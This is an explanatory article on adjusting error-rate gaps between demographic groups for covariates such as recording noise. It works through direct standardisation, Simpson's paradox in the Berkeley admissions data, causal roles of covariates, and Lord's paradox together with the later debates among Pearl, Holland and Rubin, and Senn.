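# Adjusting error-rate gaps between demographic groups for covariates, and what Lord's paradox shows about it

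## What does it mean to adjust an error-rate gap for covariates?

An error-rate gap is the difference between how often a model errs on one group of people and how often it errs on another. Speech recognisers, face-matching systems and medical risk scores often do worse on some demographic groups, and auditors commonly treat the difference as evidence of unfairness. The groups may also differ in features that make the model's task easier or harder, such as recording quality, age or severity of illness. To adjust the gap, an analyst compares the groups at equal values of one or more of these features, called covariates. The gap may then shrink, vanish or change direction. Statisticians have known a version of this problem since 1967 as Lord's paradox, in which two sound analyses of the same data, one adjusted and one not, reach conflicting conclusions about two groups.

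An error rate is the share of cases a model gets wrong, and auditors often compute it within a class of cases. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it labels negative. A face-verification system, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, makes a false positive when it matches photographs of different people and a false negative when it fails to match photographs of the same person. If the system controls an office door, a false positive lets an intruder in and a false negative shuts an employee out, so it matters which rate differs between groups. Speech recognition has its own measure, word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct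 version.

A single overall accuracy rate can hide poor performance on a small group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, imagine a test set with 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about all of the 90 and wrong about all of the 10 is 90% accurate overall. The usual remedy is disaggregated evaluation, reporting a model's performance separately for each group. This practice is now ubiquitous, but Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that using it uncritically can mislead.

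A covariate is any measured feature of a case, other than group membership and the model's output, that an analyst might hold fixed. The raw gap is the difference between two groups' error rates with no covariates held fixed. The adjusted gap is the difference when the groups are compared at the same values, or the same distribution, of the chosen covariates.

### A recogniser, two groups and some noise

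Suppose a company tests a speech recogniser on 1,000 recordings from each of two groups of speakers, A and B. It counts a recording as an error if its transcript contains any mistake. Some recordings are clean and some are noisy.

| | Group A: recordings | Group A: errors | Group B: recordings | Group B: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| Noisy | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 144 (18%) |
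| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 152 (15.2%) |

The recogniser's overall error rate is almost twice as high for B as for A, a raw gap of 7.2 percentage points. But its error rate is lower for B within each recording condition, by one point on clean recordings and two points on noisy ones.

The table is correct. A group's overall rate is the average of its clean and noisy rates, weighted by its own mix of recordings. For A, this is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. For B, it is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 18% = 15.2%. B's overall rate is higher because most of its recordings are noisy, while most of A's are clean. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, attributes the surprise to a habit of treating an overall percentage as the simple average of the subgroup percentages, which is right only when the subgroups are the same size.

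The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers have raised the same worry about real recordings. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that background noise affects recognisers and that some groups are more likely to have noisy recordings, such as speakers of low socioeconomic status in Fair-Speech, a benchmark of people reading out requests to a voice assistant. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, call overlap between demographic group and recording quality "a standing concern" in the field. But adjusting for noise can also widen the gap, unlike in the example. When Herron, Richard and colleagues adjusted error rates on Fair-Speech for an estimate of noise, the ratio between the worst-served and the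 best-served group grew by 15% on average.

### Stratification and direct standardisation

The simplest way to adjust is to stratify, which means sorting the cases into strata, each with a single value of the covariate, and comparing the groups within each stratum. The table's clean and noisy rows are two such strata. The gap is one point in the clean row and two points in the noisy row, both in B's favour.

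With two strata a reader can take in both gaps at once. With fifty, most people want one number, and direct standardisation supplies it. The analyst picks a common mix of strata, called the standard, and works out what each group's overall rate would be if its cases had that mix. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of each stratum in the standard, and r₁, r₂ and so on are one group's error rates in those strata, then

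standardised rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

If both groups were half clean and half noisy, A's error rate would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%, and B's would be 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 18% = 11%. The adjusted gap is 1.5 points in B's favour, whereas the raw gap was 7.2 points against B.

The technique is much older than machine learning. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, credit it to an actuary named Neison, who presented it to the Statistical Society of London in January 1844. A month earlier, Chadwick had proposed comparing the health of districts by their average age at death. Neison objected that no two districts had the same distribution of ages among the living, and recalculated the figures as if each district had the age distribution of the metropolis.

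The adjusted gap depends on which mix of recordings the analyst chooses as the standard. With A's mix, the error rates are 8% for A and 6.8% for B, a gap of 1.2 points. With B's mix, they are 17% and 15.2%, a gap of 1.8 points. Here the choice changes only the size of the gap, because B has the lower error rate in both strata and every mix gives a gap between one and two points. If B did better on clean recordings and worse on noisy ones, the choice of standard could determine which group had the lower adjusted error rate.

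Standardised rates are also hypothetical, and they can differ greatly from the actual rates, as Thurber, Thandrayen and colleagues (2021) show in *Reflection on modern methods*. In the Australian states and territories they studied, 414 of every 100,000 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people died in 2016. Standardised to the age distribution of Australia as a whole, whose population is much older, the rate is 908 per 100,000. The choice of standard also changes the comparison with other Australians. The standardised Indigenous death rate is 1.61 times theirs under the national standard and 2.05 times theirs under a standard drawn from the Indigenous population. Likewise, the 12.5% error rate in the recogniser example is calculated only for comparison with 11%, and no group of speakers in the example has that error rate.

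Some evaluators avoid choosing a standard by holding the covariate at a single value, such as by testing a face recogniser only on people without glasses. Barocas and colleagues warn that this hides what happens at the other values. Poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light will miss part of the disparity. Likewise, a company that tested its recogniser only on clean recordings would find the one-point gap but miss the two-point gap in the noisy stratum, which contains most of B's recordings.

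### Simpson's paradox and the Berkeley admissions

Statisticians call a reversal like the one in the table Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Its best-known example concerns people's decisions rather than a model's errors, but the arithmetic is the same.

For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, considered 12,763 graduate applications. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that this was 277 fewer women than expected if both sexes had had the same chance of admission. Departments made most of the decisions, so the researchers looked for the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had a statistically significant shortage of women, totalling 26, and six had a significant shortage of men, totalling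 64. These departments therefore did not account for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

The explanation was that women generally applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. When Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women admitted to each department and added up the results, they found that Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than expected.

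Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, an excerpt from their statistics textbook, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
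| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

The raw gap is 15 points in favour of men. Freedman and colleagues then standardise to the combined pool of male and female applicants and get 39% for men and 43% for women.

The reversal is less consistent than in the recogniser example, since departments C and E admitted men at the higher rate. It also depends almost entirely on department A, which received about a fifth of all applications but only 108 from women. Department A admitted women at a rate 20 points higher than men, which is enough to produce the whole four-point advantage, and the differences across the other five departments nearly cancel. The standardised rates of 39% and 43% don't show this, which is a good reason to print the strata next to any standardised figure.

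Bickel and colleagues used "bias" to mean an association between sex and admission too strong to put down to chance, and "discrimination" to mean decisions that took account of sex when it had no bearing on an applicant's qualifications. They assumed that the men and women applying in a given discipline were equally well qualified, and admitted that they had no practical way to test this. They cleared the admissions committees as a whole and blamed the aggregate pattern on "prior screening at earlier levels of the educational system", which steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

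### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Berkeley's raw figure favours men and its adjusted figure slightly favours women, and both are calculated correctly. To decide which one bears on a charge of discrimination, we need a view about what causes what, which we can write down as a causal diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For example, an arrow from rain to traffic accidents means that more rain would cause more accidents. Each arrow is an assumption about the world, and the data can seldom show whether it is right.

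A confounder is a common cause of the two variables being studied. In hot weather, more people buy ice cream and more people swim, so ice cream sales and drownings rise together although neither causes the other. Among days with the same temperature, the association disappears. Most people have this kind of case in mind when they talk about "controlling for" something.

A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. For example, rain causes accidents partly by making roads slippery, so slipperiness is a mediator. Rain also causes accidents by making it harder for drivers to see. The total effect of rain on accidents includes both of these paths and any others. The direct effect leaves out the path through the chosen mediator, so here it includes accidents caused by poor visibility but not those caused by slippery roads. An analyst who compared wet and dry days only on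 equally slippery roads would be estimating the direct effect, which is smaller than the total effect. A small direct effect would not show that rain is nearly harmless, because it leaves out the accidents that rain causes by making roads slippery.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can create an association between them even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. Across all cars the two faults may be unrelated, but among cars that fail to start, those with a full tank are much more likely to have a flat battery than those with an empty tank.

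Gardos (2026) summarizes this in *Causal Inference II*, lecture slides for a data science course, as a rule to adjust for confounders but not colliders, and to adjust for a mediator only if you want to know the direct effect.

On the most natural reading of the Berkeley data, department is a mediator. Upbringing and schooling differed between the sexes and influenced where people applied, which in turn influenced their chances of admission. The comparison of 44% with 35% then reflects the total effect of sex on admission, and the comparison within departments is meant to estimate the direct effect. Admissions committees are responsible for the direct effect, but someone who wants to know why fewer women reach graduate school has more reason to look at the total effect. The estimate of the direct effect could also be biased, because department may be a collider as well. If applicants' state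 of residence influenced both their choice of department and the committee's decision, men and women within one department could differ in where they came from, and the comparison would pick up that difference along with any effect of sex.

Noise in the recogniser example can have more than one of these roles. The company may have collected its recordings at two sites, with most of the speakers from B recruited at the louder one. The site is then a common cause of who is in the sample and how noisy the recordings are, and adjusting for noise removes a difference created by how the test was run. Alternatively, B's speakers may own cheaper phones and work in louder places. Noise is then a mediator between group and error, and the adjusted gap leaves out a large part of what B's speakers experience.

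Barocas and colleagues describe a similar pair of cases in face recognition. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face-recognition systems missed true matches more often in photographs of Asian people than in photographs of Black or white people. It noted that the time elapsed between the paired photographs also differed between the groups and might account for the result. That difference looks like an accident of the test. In the other case, a system does badly on hairstyles that are more common in one gender. Barocas and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute this disparity to gender, since the link between hairstyle and gender is no coincidence. Herron and colleagues see reasons both to adjust for noise in speech recordings and to leave it in. They advise auditors to give every group recordings of equal quality, but in the same passage they observe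 that people use speech recognition in noisy places with old equipment, some groups more than others.

The company could fairly tell its critics that every recogniser struggles with noise and that this one handles B's voices slightly better than A's. A speaker from B could as fairly answer that she uses it in her own kitchen, on her own phone, and that it fails people like her nearly twice as often as it fails speakers from A. They agree about every number in the table but disagree about whether B's noisy recordings excuse the model or are part of the complaint.

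## What is Lord's paradox?

Frederic Lord imagined two statisticians who disagree in much the same way as the company and the speaker from group B. Lord worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American maker of standardised tests. He described the problem in a 1965 research bulletin, *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons*, and published it as a two-page note in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1967. *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) reprints almost all of the note.

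### The two statisticians

A large university wants to know how the food in its dining halls affects its students, and whether it affects men and women differently. It records each student's weight on arrival in September and again the following June. Two statisticians independently examine the records, and both separate the men from the women.

The first statistician finds that the women's weights have the same average and distribution in June as they had in September. He finds the same for the men. Individual students have gained or lost weight, some of them a good deal, but the gains and losses cancel out within each sex. The average change score, which is the later measurement minus the earlier one, is therefore zero for both sexes. He concludes that there is no evidence that the diet had any effect, or that it affected the sexes differently.

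The second statistician uses analysis of covariance, a regression of June weight on sex and September weight. In effect, he fits a straight line for each sex that predicts a student's June weight from their September weight. The two lines have essentially the same slope, but the men's line is higher by a statistically significant margin. He concludes that the men gained more than the women, after allowing for their different starting weights. He explains that if you pick a group of men and a group of women with the same distribution of September weights, the men will gain substantially more during the year.

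Lord drew this as a scatter plot, with September weight on the horizontal axis and June weight on the vertical axis. A solid line rises at 45 degrees from the origin, and any student on it weighed the same both times. The women's points form an ellipse, and the men's form another, further up and to the right. Both ellipses are centred on the 45-degree line because neither sex's average weight changed. Lord also drew a dotted regression line through each ellipse. The dotted lines are parallel and flatter than the 45-degree line, and the men's line is above the women's at every starting weight.

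Lord thought both conclusions were "visibly correct", assuming that straight lines fit the data. A dietician who hired only one of the statisticians would have believed very different things depending on which one it was.

Every student ate in the dining halls, so the records cannot show what anyone would have weighed on other food. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lord's 'paradox' explained* that Lord drops the diet after his introduction, and that his statisticians argue only about the difference between the sexes. They also note that the two ellipses barely overlap. Few men and women started at the same weight, so the second statistician's comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the lines are straight, even where there are few students to check it against.

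### Why the two answers differ

Suppose the women average 60 kg and the men 70 kg in both September and June. Let D0 be the gap between the averages in September and D1 the gap in June, so both are 10 kg. Let b be the slope of the regression lines, and suppose it is 0.6. If one student weighs a kilogram more than another of the same sex in September, we expect the first to weigh 0.6 kg more in June.

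The first statistician subtracts the women's average change from the men's, which is the same as subtracting the September gap from the June gap. He gets 10 − 10 = 0 kg.

The second statistician compares a man and a woman who started at the same weight, say 60 kg. Each group's regression line passes through its average point, so we expect a man who weighed 70 kg in September, the average for men, to weigh 70 kg in June. We expect 0.6 kg less for each kilogram he started below that average, so a man who started at 60 kg should weigh 70 − 6 = 64 kg in June. We expect a woman who started at 60 kg, the average for women, to still weigh 60 kg. The adjusted gap is 4 kg.

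In general:

change-score gap = D1 − D0

adjusted gap = D1 − b·D0

adjusted gap − change-score gap = (1 − b)·D0

The lines are parallel, so the adjusted gap is the same at every starting weight:

| September weight | Woman's expected June weight | Man's expected June weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kg | 60 kg | 64 kg | 4 kg |
| 65 kg | 63 kg | 67 kg | 4 kg |
| 70 kg | 66 kg | 70 kg | 4 kg |
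| 80 kg | 72 kg | 76 kg | 4 kg |

In every row, a man's expected weight change is 4 kg higher than a woman's, yet men and women have the same average change. This is possible because most of the men start near 70 kg or above and most of the women start near 60 kg or below. The expected change is zero for a man who starts at 70 kg and for a woman who starts at 60 kg. Men who start above 70 kg tend to lose weight, which offsets the gains of the lighter men.

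The reversal in the speech recogniser's error rates also came from groups with different mixes of cases, but *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (2019) distinguishes Simpson's paradox from Lord's. In Simpson's paradox, an analyst studies one outcome with and without a covariate, whereas Lord's statisticians study different outcomes, one the change in weight and the other June weight.

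Both statisticians take September weight into account. Tu and Hodges (2025), in *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models*, show that comparing change scores is equivalent to running the second statistician's regression with the slope fixed at 1. The first statistician therefore subtracts the whole September gap, while the second subtracts the fraction of it expected to persist, as estimated from the data. Someone who ignored September weight would subtract nothing and report that men weigh 10 kg more than women in June.

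The two methods can even give gaps in opposite directions. If the June gap in the example were 8 kg instead of 10 kg, the change-score gap would be −2 kg and the adjusted gap would be 2 kg. Tu and Hodges found a mild example of this when they simulated weights for 100 men and 100 women. The men started 14.7 kg heavier, and the slope was 0.77. The men's average change was 0.37 kg lower than the women's, a difference easily explained by chance, but their adjusted weight was 3.02 kg higher.

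Researchers use both methods. *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* (2023) reports that Farmus and colleagues reviewed analyses of change scores in leading psychology journals and found that 77% adjusted for the starting score. Those analyses effectively used the second statistician's method, because adjusting a change score for the starting score gives exactly the same gap as his method does.

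### When the two answers agree

The two gaps are equal if b = 1 or if D0 = 0.

If b = 1, two men who differ by a kilogram in September still differ by a kilogram, on average, in June. The second statistician then subtracts the whole September gap, as the first does.

If D0 = 0, the groups start out equal and there is nothing to subtract. Random assignment makes D0 zero, apart from chance differences. Suppose the university had randomly assigned students to two dining halls and compared the halls instead of the sexes. The students in each hall would have had about the same average weight in September, so both statisticians would have been estimating the same thing. Tennant and colleagues note that researchers generally prefer the adjusted analysis in such experiments because it is more precise.

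Chance can still leave a gap between the groups' starting scores, especially in a small experiment. Xiao, Higgins and Kasim (2017), in *An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox*, reanalysed 50 outcomes from 34 educational projects in England, most of them randomised trials. In eight of the 50, the starting scores of pupils who received the programme and those who did not differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Xiao and colleagues found that when the groups started far apart, the choice of method affected the estimated benefit and sometimes changed its sign.

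### Regression toward the mean

In Lord's story the slope has to be less than 1. The slope of a regression line is the correlation between the two measurements, multiplied by the standard deviation of the later one and divided by that of the earlier one. Lord stipulates that each sex's weights have the same spread in June as in September, so the standard deviations cancel and the slope equals the correlation. With the same average and the same spread, the correlation could be 1 only if every student weighed the same both times, and Lord stipulates that individual weights usually changed. The second statistician was therefore bound to find a gap in favour of the men, regardless of what the dining halls served.

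Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. People who are unusually heavy or light on one occasion tend to be closer to their group's average on another, because part of what made them unusual was temporary. A student may weigh more than usual in September after a summer of large meals, or less after an illness. In our example, 65 kg is light for a man and heavy for a woman, so we expect a man of that weight to gain and a woman of that weight to lose. Their weights move apart because each moves toward the average for that person's sex.

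The same thing happens backwards in time. Suppose the second statistician picks men and women who weighed the same in *June*, say 65 kg, and looks up what they weighed in September. The correlation is the same in both directions, so he should find that the men averaged 67 kg and the women 63 kg. Over the year, these men lost 2 kg and these women gained 2 kg. Matching on final weight instead of initial weight would lead him to conclude that women gain 4 kg more than men.

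Measurement error also reduces the slope. If the scales are unreliable, some of the students with high September readings weighed less than the scales showed, and their June readings will tend to be lower. Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, simulated children from two groups who took a test twice. The groups differed in ability, but no child's ability changed between the tests. Random errors in the scores were enough to produce Lord's pattern.

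Tennant and colleagues produced the same pattern from different assumptions. In their simulation, being male added 6 kg to a student's June weight at any given September weight. The change-score gap was 0 kg, and the adjusted gap was 6 kg when they used the students' true September weights. When they used imperfect measurements of September weight, the adjusted gap rose to 7.8 kg, because the errors flattened the slope and the adjustment subtracted too little of the starting gap. Averaging two September measurements reduced it to 7.0 kg.

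So a scatter plot like Lord's, with a change-score gap of zero and a positive adjusted gap, can arise when nothing has happened to either group or when different things have happened to them.

### Grades and aptitude scores

Lord returned to the problem in *Statistical Adjustments When Comparing Preexisting Groups*, a research bulletin of 1968 that *Psychological Bulletin* published the following year. This time he compares the first-year university grades of a group of underprivileged students with those of a control group. The underprivileged students have lower grades on average, but they also started university with lower scores on an aptitude test. Lord asks whether the groups' grades would still differ after allowing for the difference in aptitude scores.

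Grades and aptitude scores are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful change score. Pearl thinks Lord chose the example for this reason. The remaining choice is whether to adjust the gap in grades for aptitude.

The same formula gives the adjusted gap, with b now converting aptitude points into grade points. Suppose the control group averages 3.0 in grades and 600 in aptitude, and the underprivileged group averages 2.5 and 500. If each additional aptitude point goes with 0.003 more grade points within each group, the adjusted gap is 0.5 − 0.003 × 100 = 0.2 grade points. At 0.005 grade points per aptitude point, the adjusted gap would be zero, and at 0.006 the underprivileged group would have the higher adjusted average.

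Lord also asked why anyone would want to cancel out a difference in aptitude. As Pearl recounts it, he answered that we may have a practical way to remove the difference and want to know what would remain if we did. In his farming example, a treatment affects both a crop's yield and the height of the plants. A farmer who can control height with fertiliser would want to know how the treatment would affect yield among plants of equal height.

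But Lord saw no reason why the regression line within each group should answer that question correctly. The line describes plants that happened to grow to different heights. Plants that a farmer makes taller with fertiliser may not have the same yields as plants that grew as tall without it.

Lord's own view of the two methods is easy to misread. Shiffrin argues in *The Chasm between Scientific and Statistical Inference Demonstrated by Lord's Paradox* that Lord meant to show how absurd it was to use analysis of covariance without a good reason, and that the word "paradox" misled people into thinking this use might have been valid. Tennant and colleagues go further, saying that Lord came to favour change scores. That is hard to reconcile with a passage Xiao and colleagues quote from the 1969 paper, where Lord says that a difference between two measurements is "of no interest" unless both measure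 the same dimension. He may have preferred change scores for body weight, but they were no help with grades and aptitude.

### Medical licensing scores

Wainer and Brown examined the problem in real data on medical school admissions and licensing. According to Pearl, they asked whether a comparison of Black and white students should adjust for the difference in their admission test scores.

A later study of American medical students shows how much can depend on the answer. Rubright and colleagues, of the National Board of Medical Examiners, analysed scores on Step 1 of the US medical licensing examination. According to The Sheriff of Sodium's *USMLE Step 1* (2019), a blog post about the study, Black students scored 16.5 points lower and Hispanic students 12.1 points lower than white students of the same age, citizenship and English-language background. When the researchers also adjusted for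 university grades and scores on the medical school admission test, both gaps fell to about 5 points. The standard deviation of the scores is about 20 points, so the gap between Black and white students shrank from most of a standard deviation to about a quarter of one.

The presidents of the two organisations that sponsor the examination defended it by citing the smaller gaps. They suggested that an objective score might even counteract bias in the rest of a student's application for a hospital training post. The Sheriff of Sodium replies that hospitals see only the unadjusted score, so the larger gap is the one that affects applicants. He adds that the admission test and the licensing examination may both partly measure social advantage, in which case adjusting one for the other would hide some of the disparity.

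### Lord's conclusion

Lord wrote in 1967 that there were as many explanations of the paradox as people explaining it. His own was that researchers want to know how two groups would have compared if they had started out the same, but with the data they usually have, "there simply is no logical or statistical procedure that can be counted on" to show this.

Pearl calls this conclusion premature, and other statisticians have proposed their own resolutions of the paradox. Lord was writing about groups that already differ before the study begins. Random assignment avoids the problem for diets and teaching programmes, but researchers cannot randomly assign people a sex or a race.

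## Which of Lord's two statisticians is right?

Lord's university wanted to know the effect of its diet, and a diet has an effect only in comparison with another diet. Lord gave no figures for what the students would have weighed in June on another diet. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, who wrote about the paradox in the early 1980s, based their answer on those missing weights.

### Weights on a diet nobody ate

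In Holland and Rubin's framework, each student has two possible June weights, one after a year of eating in the dining halls and one after a year on a comparison diet. The effect of the dining halls on a student is the difference between the two.

Holland and Rubin accepted both statisticians' descriptions of the weights. But if the statisticians made claims about the diet's effect, Holland and Rubin wrote, "neither would be correct or incorrect" (quoted in Tennant and colleagues). Each would rely on an assumption about the missing weights that cannot be tested from the records.

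Wainer and Brown, whom Pearl quotes, spelled out these assumptions. The first statistician assumes that each student would have weighed the same in June as in September on the comparison diet. Any change in a student's weight is then the effect of the dining halls. The average change is zero for both sexes, so the dining halls had no average effect on either.

The second statistician assumes that June weight on the comparison diet would have depended on September weight along a straight line. Take the example from the previous section, in which women average 60 kg and men 70 kg in both months, and suppose that the line for both sexes is

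June weight = 24 + 0.6 × September weight

On the comparison diet, the women would then have averaged 60 kg in June and the men 66 kg. They actually averaged 60 kg and 70 kg so, as the second statistician concluded, the dining halls made no difference to the women's average and added 4 kg to the men's.

Other assumptions about the comparison diet give other answers. If each extra kilogram in September would have gone with an extra 1.2 kg in June on that diet, the men's weight lead over the women would have grown, so the dining halls made it 2 kg smaller than it would otherwise have been. Pearl reports that Holland and Rubin tried several models of the comparison diet and found that the difference between the effects on men and women could be positive or negative.

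The first statistician's comparison of the sexes is correct as long as men's and women's weights would have changed by the same amount on average, however much individuals gained or lost. This is a weaker assumption than the one Wainer and Brown ascribe to him, which sounds absurd because people's weights do change over nine months.

Pearl objects that none of this explains why Lord's story is surprising. A reader who has never thought about a comparison diet still finds it odd that men gain more than women at every starting weight but no more overall. Most of us expect a difference that holds in every subgroup to hold in the whole population, which is called the sure-thing principle. Pearl argues that the principle applies to causal effects, and only when each subgroup's share of the population stays the same. The share of students at each starting weight differs between women and men, so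 the principle does not apply.

### Total and direct effects of sex

Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, treats the dining halls as a fixed background and asks how sex affects weight gain. Researchers dispute whether sex can count as a cause, and Holland and Rubin thought it could not. If it can, September weight is a mediator, because sex affects September weight, which in turn affects June weight.

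His linear model has three coefficients. The letters differ from those in the previous section, where b was the slope of the regression lines.

- a is the effect of sex on September weight, which is 10 kg in the example.
- c is the effect of an extra kilogram in September on June weight, which is 0.6 kg.
- b is the effect of sex on June weight that does not pass through September weight, which is 4 kg.

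Sex affects weight gain in three ways: directly (b), by raising the September weight that partly persists until June (a × c), and by raising the September weight that we subtract (−a). Adding these up gives

total effect on gain = b + ac − a = b − a(1 − c)

direct effect on gain = b

The total effect is zero when b = a(1 − c). This holds in the example, where b is 4 and 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. Men start 10 kg heavier, and only 6 kg of that difference would remain without the direct effect of being male. The direct effect adds the other 4 kg, so men are still 10 kg heavier at the end and the difference in average gain is zero.

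On this account, the first statistician correctly estimates the total effect of sex on weight gain and the second correctly estimates the direct effect, so their answers are compatible. Pearl compares them to the effects of smallpox inoculation, which could cause a fatal reaction but reduced deaths overall by preventing the disease.

The account holds only if September and June weight have no unmeasured common cause. Pearl uses a real puzzle about babies to show what can go wrong otherwise. Low-birth-weight babies are less likely to die if their mothers smoked, although smoking is harmful. A baby may be small because its mother smoked or for some other reason, such as a serious illness, and the other reasons tend to be more dangerous. Among small babies, those of non-smokers are therefore more likely to have one of these dangerous conditions. Birth weight is a mediator between smoking and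 death, but it is also a collider because smoking and illness both affect it, so holding it fixed makes smoking look protective.

An unmeasured trait could distort the second statistician's result of 4 kg in the same way. The first statistician's result of zero is safer because he does not hold September weight fixed.

### When students choose between two halls

Wainer and Brown removed sex from the story. In their version, the two ellipses in Lord's scatter plot represent students in two dining halls that serve different diets. Heavier students tend to choose hall B, and the question is how eating in hall B instead of hall A affects weight.

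September weight is now a confounder, because it affects both the choice of hall and June weight. It cannot be a mediator, since the university weighed the students before they ate in either hall. Pearl concludes that only the second statistician is right.

Suppose the students in hall A have the women's numbers from the running example and those in hall B have the men's. The adjusted gap is again 4 kg, and it is now the effect of eating in hall B instead of hall A. The first statistician misses this effect because he compares the two halls' average gains, although the group in hall B is heavier and would have lost weight on hall A's diet.

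Pearl thinks both statisticians are right if the ellipses represent men and women, but he thinks one of them is wrong if the ellipses represent students who chose different halls, even though the numbers are the same.

Wainer and Brown thought that both statisticians could be right in the two-hall version, given different untestable assumptions. Pearl replies that "no assumption whatsoever" would justify the first statistician's conclusion. That is true if September weight is the only common cause of hall and June weight, as in Pearl's diagram, but not in general.

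Suppose students choose a hall according to their build, which stays the same all year, and each student's weight on a given day is their build plus a temporary fluctuation. Suppose also that the two diets have identical effects. The average weights are still 60 kg and 70 kg in both months, and fluctuations of the right size will give a slope of 0.6. The scatter plot looks exactly as before, but now the first statistician's estimate of zero is correct, and the second's estimate of 4 kg is an artefact of regression toward the mean. Pearl says that his analysis assumes no unobserved confounders, and build would be one.

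The first statistician has to assume what economists call parallel trends, which means that the groups' averages would have changed by the same amount if both had received the same treatment. The second has to assume what they call ignorability, which means that, among people with the same starting score, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would have done with or without it.

Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, show that the wrong assumption leads to an error in a predictable direction. Suppose a treatment raises the outcome and its recipients start out lower, as with remedial lessons. A researcher who assumes parallel trends when ignorability holds will overestimate the effect, and one who assumes ignorability when parallel trends holds will underestimate it. Students in hall B start out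 heavier, so the errors are reversed. If ignorability holds, the effect of hall B is 4 kg and the change score is too low. If parallel trends holds, the effect is zero and the adjusted gap is too high.

### Senn's objection: there are only two halls

Stephen Senn, a medical statistician, criticised Pearl's verdict on the two-hall version in a series of posts on the blog Error Statistics. In *Rothamsted Statistics meets Lord's Paradox*, he calls the first statistician "unambiguously wrong" but the second "not unambiguously right".

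Senn points out that the university gives the same diet to everyone who eats in a hall. Hall B may also have larger portions, a livelier bar or a longer walk to lectures. With only one hall on each diet, the effects of these differences can't be separated from the effect of the diet. Tossing a coin to decide which hall gets which diet would not help, because there would still be only two halls. He reasons that if an analysis fails even in a randomised experiment, it cannot be safe when students choose for themselves.

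The second statistician may also be using the wrong slope. He estimates it from students within the same hall, then uses it to correct a difference between halls. But the average June weights of different halls may depend on their average September weights with a different slope. Senn (2021), in *The Many Halls Problem*, simulated students in many halls and estimated a slope of 0.957 within halls and 0.42 between them. The between-hall slope was the appropriate one for judging the diets. For two halls that differed by 10 kg in both months, the adjusted gap would be about 0.4 kg with the within-hall slope and 5.8 kg with the between-hall slope. With only one hall on each diet, nobody can estimate the between-hall slope separately from the effect of diet.

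Another problem is the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth because of chance. Even if the second statistician weighed 200 students, he has only one comparison between halls, so he can't tell how much two halls would differ if they served the same food. If he calculates his standard error from the variation among students, he treats each student as a separate test of the diet, a mistake known as pseudoreplication. With ten students in each of 20 halls, and ten halls on each diet, he would still have 200 students but could also see how much halls on the same diet varied.

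Senn demonstrated this in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing* by simulating 20 pairs of halls. In every pair, one diet made students 5 kg lighter than the other, and the halls also had effects of their own. After adjustment for September weight, the results significantly favoured the better diet in some pairs and the worse diet in others. When Senn removed the halls' own effects, all 20 pairs favoured the better diet. A researcher with only one pair could not tell whether the halls had effects of their own.

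Pearl (2019), in *Lord's Paradox*, agrees that the second statistician needs an untestable assumption, as does anyone who infers an effect from data like these. He considers standard errors irrelevant to the paradox, because the two statisticians would still disagree if each ellipse contained infinitely many students. He distinguishes identification (whether perfect knowledge of the distributions would determine the effect) from estimation (what we can learn from a limited sample), and thinks Lord's paradox is entirely about identification.

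Pearl also accepts that if the halls have their own effects on weight (his example is a hall that offers free advice on weight-watching), the second statistician must adjust for hall as well as September weight. This concedes most of Senn's point about the two-hall story. Adjusting for hall means comparing students in the same hall who eat different diets, and there are none when each hall serves only one diet.

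Senn answered the point about infinite samples by asking whether the number of students or the number of halls becomes infinite. Adding students to two halls makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the halls' own effects, which average out as more halls are added. He asked Pearl whether a researcher with very few students could make up for the shortage by weighing each of them dozens of times.

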